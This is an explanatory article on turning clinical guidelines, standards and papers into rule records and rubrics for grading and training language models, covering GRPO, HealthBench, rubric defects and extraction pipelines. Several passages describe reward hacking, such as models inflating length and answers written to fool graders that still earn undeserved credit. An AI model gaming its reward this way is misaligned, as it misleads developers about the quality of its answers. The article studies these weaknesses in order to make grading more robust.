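# Turning expert knowledge into machine-readable rules for training language models

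## What a rule library is and why it is used to train language models

A rule library is a versioned collection of rules in a form that a program or a language model can apply. The rules come from expert sources such as clinical guidelines, technical standards, research papers and databases. Each entry, called a rule record, holds a rule with its scope, exceptions, source, date and status. Many rules are criteria, statements about an answer that a grader can mark as met or not met. Others give the valid range of a quantity or name a failure condition, a circumstance in which experts know a method or treatment goes wrong. Developers use rule libraries to score a language model's answers during training and to produce examples for it to learn from.

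One reason to build a rule library is that expert time is expensive. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 141 physicians built a Chinese medical benchmark (a fixed test for comparing models) of 2,500 cases. Writing each case took between 8 and 16 physician-hours, or about 30,000 hours in total, and independent review took another 2 to 4 hours per case. The cases and a method for marking the answers cost around RMB 1.6 million. A model in training produces far more than 2,500 answers, and its answers change as it learns, so hiring physicians to read them all is impractical.

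Much of what the physicians would check is already written down, though. King observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that most explicit human knowledge is in ordinary written text. But it is scattered. A referral threshold appears in a guideline, a drug interaction in a database, and a warning about a laboratory method in the discussion section of a paper. A library built from documents will also miss the part of experts' knowledge that consists of habits no one has written down.

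### One rule from a guideline

NICE, the UK body that issues clinical guidelines, publishes *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026), a guideline for recognising cancer in general practice. To check for pancreatic cancer, it recommends that doctors consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have weight loss and any one of seven other signs: diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, constipation or new-onset diabetes. If CT is not available, it recommends considering an urgent ultrasound.

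Suppose someone tells a model that their father is 67, has lost weight and now has back pain, and asks what the doctor should do. A grader with the rule can check the model's answer using yes-or-no questions. Does it mention a CT scan? Does it convey that the scan is urgent? Does it recommend ultrasound only where CT is unavailable? Does it avoid requiring a third sign before anyone acts? The grader doesn't need a medical degree to answer these questions.

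NICE uses standard wording to mark how strong a recommendation is. "Consider" marks the weaker grade, so an answer that calls the scan compulsory misreports the rule. In recommendations labelled 2005, however, "consider" may not mark strength at all. NICE also states that its recommendations are not mandatory and do not override a clinician's responsibility to decide for the individual patient.

The rule works alongside others. If the father had abdominal pain instead, and his weight loss was unexplained, a second recommendation would apply, which is to offer a stool test for bowel cancer from the age of 40. If he had jaundice, a third would apply, which is to refer people from the age of 40. A man of 58 with weight loss and back pain falls outside the pancreatic rule, but NICE still advises doctors to consider a review for people who have a risk symptom and don't meet the criteria. A program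 that recommended no action whenever no rule matched would therefore handle his case incorrectly.

### How a rule reaches the model

The simplest way to supervise a model is fine-tuning on example answers. The developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more likely. The model learns what the examples contain but also picks up their omissions, which can be large even when experts write the examples. Zheng and colleagues asked hospital physicians to answer 285 of their cases and had an independent group of physicians mark the results. The answers met 34% of the criteria, about 10 out of 30. Busy doctors write briefly and a long list of criteria rewards mentioning everything, so the score is weak evidence of incompetence, but it does show that experts' answers can fall well short of experts' criteria.

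In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its known weakness is reward hacking, in which the model's score rises while its answers get worse by the standard the developers wanted the score to measure. Length is the usual example, because reward models often give long answers higher scores whether or not the extra words help.

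Many rule-based systems use a variant called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, set out how it works. The model writes several answers to one prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm computes for each an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers to a prompt meet 2, 4, 4 and 6 of ten criteria. The mean is 4, so training makes the answer that met 6 more likely and the answer that met 2 less likely, and does not push the probability of the other two up or down. A clipping term limits how far one update can move the model. If all four answers meet the same number of criteria, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A criterion that every answer passes raises all the scores equally, so it is useless for this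 kind of training, even if it is true and important.

The reward can come from a checker or a judge. A checker is a program that decides whether an answer meets a criterion without using a language model, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a number with the correct one. A judge is a language model that reads the answer and decides. Checkers are harder to fool, and DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, used rules for accuracy and format instead of a learned reward model when it trained its reasoning model R1. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a "verification gap" between mathematics and coding, where automatic rewards work, and open-ended tasks, which have no automatic test of correctness. The NICE rule needs both a checker and a judge. A checker can decide whether 67 is at least 60 once the age has been extracted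 from the text, but a judge has to decide whether a paragraph of advice conveys urgency.

Language models give inconsistent verdicts when they judge answers against rules. Wang and Xiong ran a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 times on the same answers and rules, at a setting that lets the output vary. On average, about 83% of its verdicts matched its majority verdict. They take this as a sign of high consistency, which seems generous, since 100 tosses of a fair coin would match their majority about 54% of the time and a rule-checking program would always agree with itself.

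### Rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an answer to a particular prompt. It divides up the judgment of how good the answer is, which a judge would otherwise return as a single number that no one can inspect. Chen and colleagues require a rubric to have explicit criteria in natural language, a clear structure, and a division into mutually independent units that different graders can evaluate reproducibly. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric for a prompt *x* as a set of criteria, R(x) = {c₁, …, c_K}, and distinguish it from a "constitution", a set of general principles that developers fix before they have seen any prompt. A rule library, like a constitution, exists before the prompt arrives. The rubric consists of the few rules from the library that apply to the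 prompt, worded to fit the case.

OpenAI published the main medical example, HealthBench, in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 unique criteria covering accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following. The median conversation has 11 criteria. A language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations, so the physicians worked mainly on the criteria. They were still involved for 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), which cites the HealthBench paper.

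Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, but never zero, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). The judge sees the conversation and one criterion at a time and returns "met" or "not met". The conversation's score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, so a harmful answer can score below zero. Negative criteria describe faults, so "met" means that the answer has the fault. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions, which explain this and add that an answer must satisfy every part of a compound criterion, though it need not include every example in a list of examples.

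To check how far these verdicts can be trusted, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, reran HealthBench's own test of its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 3,000 answers that physicians had already graded. The judge's macro-F1, which averages its accuracy on "met" and on "not met" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate, was 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 OpenAI had reported. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect score is impossible because physicians disagree with one another. The judge is good enough to rank models over thousands of criteria, but a single verdict on a single answer is much less reliable.

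Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation. The exception is a set of 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations and which several physicians validated for critical behaviours such as sending someone to emergency care. In the sample that *Does the Citation Matter?* graded, 85% of the 41,180 criteria were specific to one conversation. Even case-specific criteria can contain reusable material. Zheng and colleagues found that many of theirs named particular drugs and doses, laboratory thresholds, clinical scoring tools or guideline citations, which published sources already contain. Physicians who write criteria case by case probably spend part of their time copying out the same thresholds, and a library could save them that work.

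### Expert systems and guideline languages

Storing expert knowledge as rules is an old idea. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team developed in the 1960s and 1970s, worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data by combining rules of chemistry with a search through the possibilities. King calls it the world's first expert system, and programs of this type dominated AI in the 1980s. Unlike a language model, such a program always reached correct conclusions if its facts and rules were correct and its inference engine was sound, and it let users trace each conclusion back to its premises. The "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" held these programs back. Experts often could not articulate the tacit knowledge behind their judgements, and when they could, engineers had to work with them to turn it into formal rules by hand.

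Medicine had the same problem. *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* dates the first attempts at computable guidelines to two systems of the early 1980s, ONCOCIN and HELP, with many specialised languages following from the late 1990s. The pioneering language, Arden Syntax, puts each medical decision in its own module, which states when the rule is relevant, which conditions trigger it and what action follows. The NICE rule on pancreatic cancer would fit easily into such a module. The modules were hard to link to patient records because each defined its data in local terms and hospitals had no standard format. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* calls this defect by its usual name, the "curly braces problem". PROforma, a later language, describes care that unfolds over time as a network of actions, requests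 for data, decisions and plans.

Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, describe manually encoding a British guideline on high blood pressure so that pharmacists could monitor patients. The lead clinician wrote a customised version on paper, and the team then found ambiguities in it that only clinicians could settle. PROforma's own notation was too awkward for these discussions, so the team drew the logic in a general-purpose diagram language and translated it afterwards. Even after this work on a single guideline, they left some choices to the doctor, such as the second drug for a patient who needs two. Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, still describe manual encoding as error-prone and taking months.

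Language models have made translating expert knowledge into rules less work. They can pick out the entities, quantities and conditions in a paper or guideline and write them in a common format or directly as code. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft executable rules for clinical guidelines, then audited the code, tested it on examples and reviewed it themselves. Once the rules are frozen, the same patient data always lead to the same decision path, as in the old expert systems.

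King concludes that the bottleneck can now be overcome and that certified knowledge can be produced at scale, provided that the knowledge is checked after extraction, since models still make mistakes with complex tables, figures and conditions that a paper leaves implicit. Results in medicine are more modest. Altammami and colleagues found 47 studies between 2001 and 2025 that tested some form of automation in guideline development. Language models did well on structured fields and worse on content that needs interpretation, and no study demonstrated a validated pipeline from finding the evidence to appraising the finished rules in a working guideline programme. Drafting rules now takes little effort, but experts still have to do much of the work of checking that the drafts are right.

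### Rules from experts and rules from preferences

Developers can also infer rules from choices between answers, without consulting any expert source. AutoRule, Wang and Xiong's method, starts from pairs of answers with the preferred one labeled. A reasoning model explains why the preferred answer is better, extracts rule-like statements from the explanation, and merges duplicates, which typically shrinks the list to 1 or 2% of its original size. During training, a judge checks each new answer against every remaining rule, and the share of rules met goes into the reward alongside the usual reward model's score. The method works at least in chat, where it was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length. The trained model won 21.6% of comparisons, against 16.8% for the best alternative that Wang and Xiong tried.

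An AutoRule rule looks much like a rule from NICE, and the same judge can apply both. Their content differs because preference data can only yield what the raters noticed. The rules that AutoRule drew from its main dataset mostly concern conversational quality. No amount of such data will produce the age threshold of 60 for a pancreatic scan unless the raters knew it and used it to choose between responses. Preference data is the better source for rules about tone and length, since clinical guidelines contain little about either.

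The two also differ in how people can settle disputes about a rule. Anyone who doubts the pancreatic rule can compare its wording with recommendation 1.2.5 of the guideline, and if NICE revises that recommendation, the library's maintainers know which record to change. An inferred rule has no source passage to check, so people can only collect more preferences and see whether the rule still predicts them.

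## Deciding what each rule must record

People can trace a rule to its source only if the rule's record includes that source. A guideline also gives context for each recommendation, such as who it covers and when it was last revised, which is lost when someone copies out a single sentence. The table lists the fields a rule record needs, with NICE's pancreatic cancer rule as the example.

| Field | Entry for the pancreatic rule | What goes wrong without it |
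|---|---|---|
| Population or scope | People in general practice aged 60 and over | A grader applies the rule to a man of 35 |
| Condition | Weight loss and any one of seven listed signs | Everyone over 60 appears to need a scan |
| Required action or criterion | Consider an urgent CT scan | A grader knows the case matters but not what a good answer contains |
| Range with unit | Age ≥ 60 years | In a rule about infants, "under 6" could mean months or years |
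| Exceptions | Urgent ultrasound where CT is unavailable | Correct answers lose marks in places without CT |
| Failure conditions | Patients who don't match may still need a review | A program treats "no match" as "no action" |
| Strength | "Consider", the weaker grade | An answer that calls the scan compulsory passes |
| Source passage | Recommendation 1.2.5, word for word | Nobody can settle a dispute about the wording |
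| Date | Date of the guideline version used | Nobody can tell whether a revision affects the rule |
| Jurisdiction | England | The model gives a patient in Texas referral advice meant for England |
| Rule it replaces | Identifier of the earlier version, if any | Old and new versions both stay active |

Existing systems record parts of this list. *MedGuideX* (2026), which turns guidelines into code, has a language model extract the population, condition, action, exceptions and evidence grade of each recommendation. It discards any recommendation that doesn't describe a concrete action or doesn't fit the pattern "if this condition, then this action". *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) collects the document's title, date and issuing body, and the exact text of each recommendation. Its prompt tells the model to infer a missing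 detail from the surrounding text, and to write "(none)" only if that fails. This seems risky unless the record marks which details the model inferred, since users of the record couldn't otherwise tell a guessed population from a stated one.

The strength field is easy to muddle because "strength" can mean several things. The same prompt asks for both the level of evidence and the strength of the recommendation, which can differ: a panel may strongly recommend an inexpensive precaution on thin evidence. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) adds two more. It sorts the conditions that trigger a guideline into strong, moderate and weak, according to how well they tie the guideline to the case, and separately grades the risk of leaving the guidance out, from low to critical. A library that combines all of these into one "weight" can't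 separate them later.

### Criteria, valid ranges and failure conditions

Criteria, valid ranges and failure conditions need different checks. For a criterion, the grader only has to mark the statement as met or not met.

To check a valid range, the grader has to find a number in the answer, convert its unit, confirm that the circumstances match and compare it with the limits. The rule should record the unit because the fasting glucose threshold for diabetes is 7.0 in mmol/L but 126 in mg/dL, and a reading of 7 mg/dL would be a medical emergency. It should also specify whether the limits mark what is possible or what is acceptable. An answer containing an oxygen saturation of 104% is wrong because that value is impossible. A saturation of 84% is possible but alarming, so an answer that reports it may be right, and the grader should check whether the answer responds to it properly.

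A grader checks a failure condition in two steps. For example, doctors should not give metformin, a diabetes drug, to people with severe kidney impairment. The grader first decides whether the patient has this condition and, if so, whether the answer avoids the drug. Often the prompt doesn't mention the kidneys, so the first step needs a third possible result, "unknown". In that case, a good answer would probably ask about kidney function.

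A scientific formula has both a range in which it holds and a failure condition. The usual formula for a pendulum's period, T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity, assumes a small swing. It is accurate to within 1% up to about 23° either side of vertical, and beyond that it increasingly underestimates the period. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 334 university-level problems, tests whether models include this sort of information. Each problem comes with some of ten constraints. The "applicability range" constraint requires an answer to name the approximation it uses, give the range in which it holds, and describe how it fails outside that range, including the correct direction of the error. GPT-5.2 did best, at 33%, and this was the constraint it failed most often.

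### Four ways to write the same rule

The simplest form of a rule is a sentence that a judge reads next to the answer: "If the patient is 60 or over and has lost weight and has at least one listed sign, the answer advises considering an urgent CT scan, or an urgent ultrasound if CT is unavailable."

A decision tree compiled to Python looks like this:

```python
def pancreatic_scan(age, weight_loss, signs, ct_available):
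    if age >= 60 and weight_loss and signs & LISTED_SIGNS:
        return "consider urgent CT" if ct_available else "consider urgent ultrasound"
    return "this rule does not apply"
```

A logic program states facts and rules, and a separate engine works out what follows from them:

```
eligible(P) :- age(P,A), A >= 60, has(P,weight_loss), has(P,S), listed_sign(S).
consider(P, urgent_ct)         :- eligible(P), ct_available.
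consider(P, urgent_ultrasound) :- eligible(P), not ct_available.
```

Constraints for a solver are statements that must all be true together:

```
age >= 60 and weight_loss and signs >= 1 and ct_available
    implies consider_ct
age >= 60 and weight_loss and signs >= 1 and not ct_available
    implies consider_ultrasound
```

The last three are more precise than the sentence, but they treat missing information differently. Suppose nobody has said whether CT is available. A judge reading the sentence will probably mention both scans. The Python function needs a value. If a programmer passes an empty one, Python treats it as false and the function recommends ultrasound. The logic program also recommends ultrasound, because its "not" means only that the engine couldn't establish that CT is available. A solver can report that neither scan follows yet. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines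 to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), which uses a language model to write logic programs, warns that clinicians must check whether a finding is absent from the record, unknown or explicitly ruled out, since this changes which rules fire.

Solver constraints also help find rules that conflict. But an "implies" constraint doesn't forbid anything when its condition is false, so these two would allow a scan for a healthy 30-year-old. Ruling that out requires another constraint.

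The sentence is the easiest form for experts to review, since any GP can read it. A tree drawn as a diagram is the next easiest, but few clinicians could spot the trouble with "not" in the logic program. Before compiling each tree, MedGuideX has a language model check it for unclear conditions, branches that lead nowhere and variables the guideline doesn't support. This should catch structural mistakes, though a model may well repeat another model's medical misreading. Clinical Quality Language, a current standard for decision support, pairs readable logic with an executable version. Even so, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026), experts from several disciplines still have to translate ambiguous exclusions into strict logic by hand. Automatic conversion tends to omit vague recommendations or translate them badly,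 so *Automatic Conversion* suggests that NICE could use these failures to find recommendations that need clearer wording.

A rule written as a sentence works best with free text, because a judge can recognise "he's dropped two stone" as weight loss. The other three formats need their variables filled in first. Lu and colleagues, whose executable guidelines appeared earlier, use a language model for this, which must choose from a fixed list of values for each condition. If a condition needs calculating, the model extracts only the raw evidence and the code does the calculation. For a rule about body mass index, for example, the model would find the height and weight, and the code would calculate the index.

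For most libraries, the best choice is to store each rule as both a sentence and executable code, with both linked to the source passage. Experts can then review the sentence, and programmers can test whether the code agrees with it.

### What a checker can decide

Few answers are checkable from start to finish, but many contain parts that are. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, therefore choose between a checker and a judge for each criterion, in training a model that answers questions about images. Each of their criteria has five parts:

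- a description of what the answer must do;
- a type, either essential or additional;
- a weight, from 1 to 3;
- a tag naming the checker to use, which is empty if a judge must decide;
- a reference object, which holds the expected value for a checker or a reference text for a judge.

The pancreatic rule could produce one criterion described as "gives the age from which the recommendation applies", with the tag for numbers and the reference 60. Another, "conveys that the scan is urgent", would have no tag, and its reference would be a sentence for the judge to compare with the answer.

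A language model extracts the value from the answer for the checker. Yu and colleagues hide the expected value from this model so that it can't copy it. They also require the checker to test a value, never a judgment. Otherwise, someone could ask the model whether the advice is sound, have the checker confirm that it returned "true", and call that an automatic check.

In one of their examples, a model had to name the part of a coal-fired power station that uses coal and water to make steam, which is the boiler. The model wrote at length about a "main heat exchange vessel" but never called it a boiler. The judge gave full credit because the description matched what a boiler does, but the extracting model found no name, so the checker gave zero.

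In their training data, a checker could decide 61% of 58,224 criteria. Most of their questions have short, definite answers, so the share is probably much lower for medical advice. They also tested the scoring on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. Removing the checkers made almost no difference on ordinary answers, but it raised undeserved credit from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that never reached a conclusion, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers written to fool the grader. The checkers help modestly but don't make the system safe, since a checker is reliable only if the value it receives is correct. Even with checkers, the answers written to fool the grader won undeserved credit on 21% of checkable criteria, compared with 14% of judged ones.

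Su and colleagues run automatic checks first and use judges when those checks don't apply or can't parse the answer. For the pendulum, a unit and dimension check would reject T = 2π√(g/L), because the right-hand side has units of 1/second and a period is in seconds. A limiting-case check substitutes an extreme value. For example, any formula meant to cover large swings must reduce to the usual one as the swing shrinks to zero, and a program can test this without being given the full formula. Another check compares numbers within a set tolerance.

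The remaining criteria go to two judges, and an answer passes only if both agree. At first the judges applied different standards. For instance, one accepted an error of 0.1 while the other required 0.01. One judge passed 68.7% of answers and the other 88.0%. After the researchers wrote the thresholds into the prompt, the rates were 79.1% and 81.4%. Judges with similar pass rates can still disagree about particular answers, but the gap shrank from 19.3 points to 2.3, which is a strong argument for storing the tolerance in the rule record.

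Each rule should also record whether an answer must show its working. Su and colleagues tell judges not to assume that a model made a check it didn't write down. Strong models got over 80% of the problems right, yet no model met every constraint on more than 30% of the problems with several constraints. Requiring written checks is reasonable for a scientific calculation that someone else must audit, but it would be bad for advice to a worried patient, who doesn't need to read about the limits of every formula.

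*SciMIF* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest inventory, listing 42 constraints in ten groups such as units, terminology, precision and procedure. It records a group, name, description and evaluation method for each constraint. Scripts check 36 of the constraints, and a judge checks the other six. Five of those six concern whether the answer followed the required steps, and the sixth concerns whether it gave the right number of distinct responses.

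These proportions make science look more checkable than it is. Sixteen of the 36 scripted constraints concern general presentation, such as valid JSON or capital letters. Others check only part of what matters. A chemistry program can reliably count the atoms in a molecule. For the constraints on method, however, a language model extracts the method from the answer and a script matches it against a pattern. This can show that an answer mentions Ohm's law, but it can hardly show that the answer used the law correctly.

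A checkable rule can also be a bad one. One of the benchmark's physics problems uses R for an unknown resistance and r for the internal resistance of the power source, yet the instructions require an answer entirely in lowercase. The model solved the problem but failed the lowercase constraint by writing symbols such as R and B. If it had complied, R and r would have become the same symbol.

### Defects in rubrics

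Some criteria are badly written, no matter who grades with them. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways this happens. It draws on 85 rubrics from five collections, some written by experts and some by language models. Three experts annotated each rubric. In the first round, the experts criticized the rubrics without preset categories, and GPT-5.2 drafted a list of defects from their comments. The experts then revised the list over four rounds, each with new rubrics, until they found nothing more to add. The current version has nine defects. The examples below are for the question about the 67-year-old father.

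| Defect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Relies on terms such as "clear" without explaining them | "Gives clear advice about tests" |
| Ungrounded | Requires a factual check but supplies no answer, source or procedure | "All statistics are accurate" |
| Non-atomic | Bundles separate requirements with no partial credit | One mark for naming CT, urgency and the reason for both |
| Missing criteria | Leaves out something the prompt requires | Nothing about which test to have |
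| Rigid | Demands more than the prompt calls for | "Uses the exact phrase 'urgent CT scan'" |
| Redundant | Scores the same thing twice | "Recommends CT" and "names CT as the scan" |
| Hackable | Rewards something easy to inflate | "Lists at least ten possible causes" |
| Misaligned | Grades the wrong task or assumes facts not in the prompt | "Explains US insurance approval" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Gives minor points more weight than essential ones | Five points for a greeting, one for the scan |

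People can apply the categories in the original eight-part list fairly consistently. Three annotators who used it agreed 87% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rubrics written by language models were more often subjective (87%, against 53% for human ones) and non-atomic (60% against 26%), while human rubrics were more often misaligned or rigid (63% against 20%). Experts also don't always get the weights right. In ten of the 48 human-written rubrics that Qi and colleagues could score for this, the criteria that a panel had rated less necessary tended to get more points.

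*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied the original list to three medical benchmarks. The main one was HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations with clinicians and 1,135 physician-written criteria. GPT-5.4 marked 65% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, 41% as subjective, 30% as non-atomic and 23% as ungrounded. A majority vote of five language models gave 56%, 16%, 11% and 21%, respectively.

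There is good reason to doubt these figures. The five models agreed poorly about which criteria were defective (average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the defect), although models agreed well when they graded answers. The misaligned-or-rigid figure may also reflect how medicine works. RIFT counts a criterion as defective if it demands something the prompt neither asks for nor implies, but patients often don't know what to ask, and a physician may rightly require a warning they didn't request. Rules from a library will constantly be open to the same objection.

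The evidence on bundled criteria is much better, because Dixit and Hosseini tested how bundling affects scores. They split each bundled criterion into equal parts, changed nothing else and had the same model regrade the same answers. Splitting should raise scores when a criterion requires all of several things, because answers can now earn partial credit, and lower them when it requires at least one, because an answer that did one used to earn full marks. In the affected HealthBench Professional conversations, splitting "all" criteria did raise scores, by 19 points, and splitting "at least one" criteria lowered them by 8 to 16. The ranking of six models stayed the same. On MentalHealthBench, where over half of the "at least one" criteria were penalties, splitting generally raised scores.

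Dixit and Hosseini recommend that benchmark authors write bundled requirements as separate items. This works well when an answer must meet all of them, but poorly when they are alternatives. If either of two drugs is correct, an answer that names one deserves full marks. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a benchmark author may have meant "at least one" literally. A rule record can prevent this ambiguity by storing whether the parts are joined by "all" or "any", as *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning* does for its triggers.

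Here is a bad criterion for the question about the father: "Gives clear, appropriate advice about tests and their urgency (10 points)." It is subjective and non-atomic. A better version has three parts:

- Advises asking the doctor about a CT scan, or an ultrasound if CT is unavailable (5 points).
- Conveys that the scan is urgent (3 points).
- Presents the scan as something to consider, without calling it compulsory (2 points).

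The first part keeps its "or" because the right scan depends on what is available. A judge must still assess all three parts, but no longer has to decide what "appropriate" means.

The second bad criterion, for a physics problem, is "The period of the pendulum is accurate (5 points)." It is ungrounded because it gives neither the correct value nor a tolerance. A better version, which a checker can decide, is "Gives a period between 1.99 and 2.03 seconds for a 1.00 m pendulum swinging 5° either side of vertical, with g = 9.81 m/s² (5 points)." The criterion must state the angle because at 60° the true period is about 2.15 seconds, and a checker using the same limits would mark a correct answer wrong.

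## Extracting rules from guidelines, standards and policies

Guidelines, standards and policies already contain instructions, so turning them into rule records is mostly translation. Developers usually choose the documents, split them into pieces, find the recommendations and identify the things each one mentions, then write the rules and have experts audit the result. Language models can now do most of this work, but early mistakes are hard to repair. If the splitting step separates a recommendation from its exception, the model writes the rule from text that lacks the exception.

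### Choosing the documents

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* began with 6,115 documents from health departments, hospitals, medical societies and guideline platforms. GPT-4o removed weaker material such as consensus statements and position papers, which left 4,792. The researchers then dropped everything published before 2015, leaving 3,418 documents, which yielded 32,155 recommendations. They avoided collecting directly from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, because its criteria for labelling something a guideline aren't transparent.

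A model can do this sorting cheaply, but nobody checked GPT-4o's choices in this case. A person should read at least a sample of the rejected documents, because the library won't show which guidelines were wrongly rejected.

Successive editions of a guideline repeat recommendations, which complicates removing duplicate documents. For example, the US recommendation of a yearly flu vaccine for everyone over six months old appears in both the 2022–23 and the 2024–25 guidance. A program can find identical files and a model can match reworded sentences, but a person should confirm which edition is in force before anyone deletes a rule.

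Even the current text of a law may be the wrong source for a rule. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied the Korean rule on which companies count as small or medium enterprises. New size limits took effect in 2015, but a provision at the end of the amending decree let companies that already had the status keep it until 31 March 2018. This provision isn't in the main text of the statute, and it is still in the published decree years after it expired. Bae wrote the rule as code and compared its results with the status listed companies had disclosed, over 10,901 company-years. Adding the provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. A model can find such a provision, but a lawyer should decide whether it applied on a given date.

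### Splitting documents without losing definitions

Long documents have to go to the model in pieces. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, compared three ways of splitting policies, including parts of the EU AI Act and HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Single sentences produced incomplete rules, because the qualifiers were often in the next sentence. Adding the neighbouring sentences restored the qualifiers, but the pieces overlapped and the model kept restating the same rule. Whole paragraphs worked best. *MedGuideX* instead splits documents between recommendations, so that each piece contains at least one complete recommendation.

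None of this helps when a paragraph uses a term defined thirty pages earlier. Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Radiology Guideline-Derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support*, deal with this problem directly. Their method, GDGraph, turns a guideline into a graph of conditions and conclusions linked by rules. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the guideline by section and keeps tables and footnotes whole.
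2. It reads every section and compiles one list of the guideline's terms, their aliases and their definitions.
3. It extracts the rules from each section. A word-matching search supplies the definitions that the section needs, and definitions that the section cites by name always stay in.
4. It groups sections that share a clinical feature or an exception, merges conditions that mean the same thing, and revises any rule that an exception elsewhere changes. Different thresholds stay separate.

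Zhou and Chen applied this to guidelines on kidney cysts, masses near the ovaries and thyroid nodules. Manual review found support in the source for 489 of 490 conditions and 266 of 276 rules. These figures don't count any rules missing from the graphs.

They then tested the graphs on 347 published cases. Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of options without writing any text, got 57.3% right on its own. When it answered the graph's questions one at a time and a program combined the answers, it got 90.8%. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, improved almost as much with the graph, from 51.9% to 82.7%. But it reached 80.1% when given passages retrieved from the guidelines instead, and on ovarian masses it did better with the passages than with the graph. Most of GPT-4o's gain therefore probably came from having the guideline's content, whatever the form. Zhou and Chen didn't give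 Jev retrieved passages, so the same may be true of Jev. They also didn't test the graphs without the list of definitions, so it is unknown how much the list contributed.

The errors show where definitions matter. In 11 thyroid cases, Jev read "ill-defined margins" or "irregular shape" as "irregular margins", which put the patient in a higher risk group. The definitions explained each term but didn't distinguish it from similar ones. A radiologist reviewing the list would be well placed to spot this, especially by checking terms that sound alike.

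*Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) addresses reasoning that runs across pages. A model that reads both text and page images first separates the pages with clinical decisions from references and administrative material. It then divides those pages into chunks, checking the next page before ending each chunk to avoid separating a heading from its text or splitting a table. Each chunk gets entry and exit labels, which name the clinical states where its reasoning starts and stops. The model builds a graph outward from the entries and can't add new exits. Finally, it merges matching states from different chunks and records where each came from. For example, if one chunk ends at recurrence after surgery and a later one starts there, it joins the two graphs.

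Kilic and colleagues tested this on one prostate cancer guideline, for which human reviewers had drawn up a reference graph with 56 links. The method found 49 of them (87.5%). AutoKG, a general tool for building knowledge graphs and the better of the two alternatives they tried, found 9. But 22 of the 71 links the method produced (31%) were wrong, which is far too many for a library to use unchecked. A reviewer can catch these by comparing each link with its page, but would have to read the guideline to find the seven missing ones.

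### Finding the recommendations

Words such as "must", "shall" and "offer" often mark a recommendation, and a simple program can search for them. Datla and colleagues include an optional filter of this kind, which also searches for exceptions, deadlines and cross-references. The filter saves money but misses obligations that lack the usual words or span several bullet points. A model then writes each rule in a fixed format, a second model checks for faults, and a third repairs them.

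To evaluate the pipeline, two people independently marked which passages contained rules and filled in the fields, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The pipeline found a rule in 55% of the marked passages in the AI Act and in 71–76% of those in the three other documents. The contents of its rules were much further from the human versions, with an average field similarity of only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is low even allowing for missed passages. Datla and colleagues describe their rules as closely matching human ones, which is a fair description of where the pipeline found rules but hardly of the rules' contents.

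Part of the shortfall comes from the task itself. Human raters agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule (kappa 0.83) but less well on which hazard the rule addressed (0.64). Developers should check whether two experts would fill in an unclear field the same way before attributing errors in it to the model.

Removing duplicate rules also removes some distinct ones. Datla and colleagues reduced 522 rules to 427 this way, but in a separate test with GPT-5-mini, the step lowered coverage from 94% to 89%. One merger of two rules from the AI Act looks doubtful. The first requires providers to verify and document that other data wouldn't be enough to detect bias. The second requires them to explain in their data-processing records why they needed sensitive data. A provider that documented its check somewhere else would satisfy the first rule but break the second. A person should approve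 mergers like this one.

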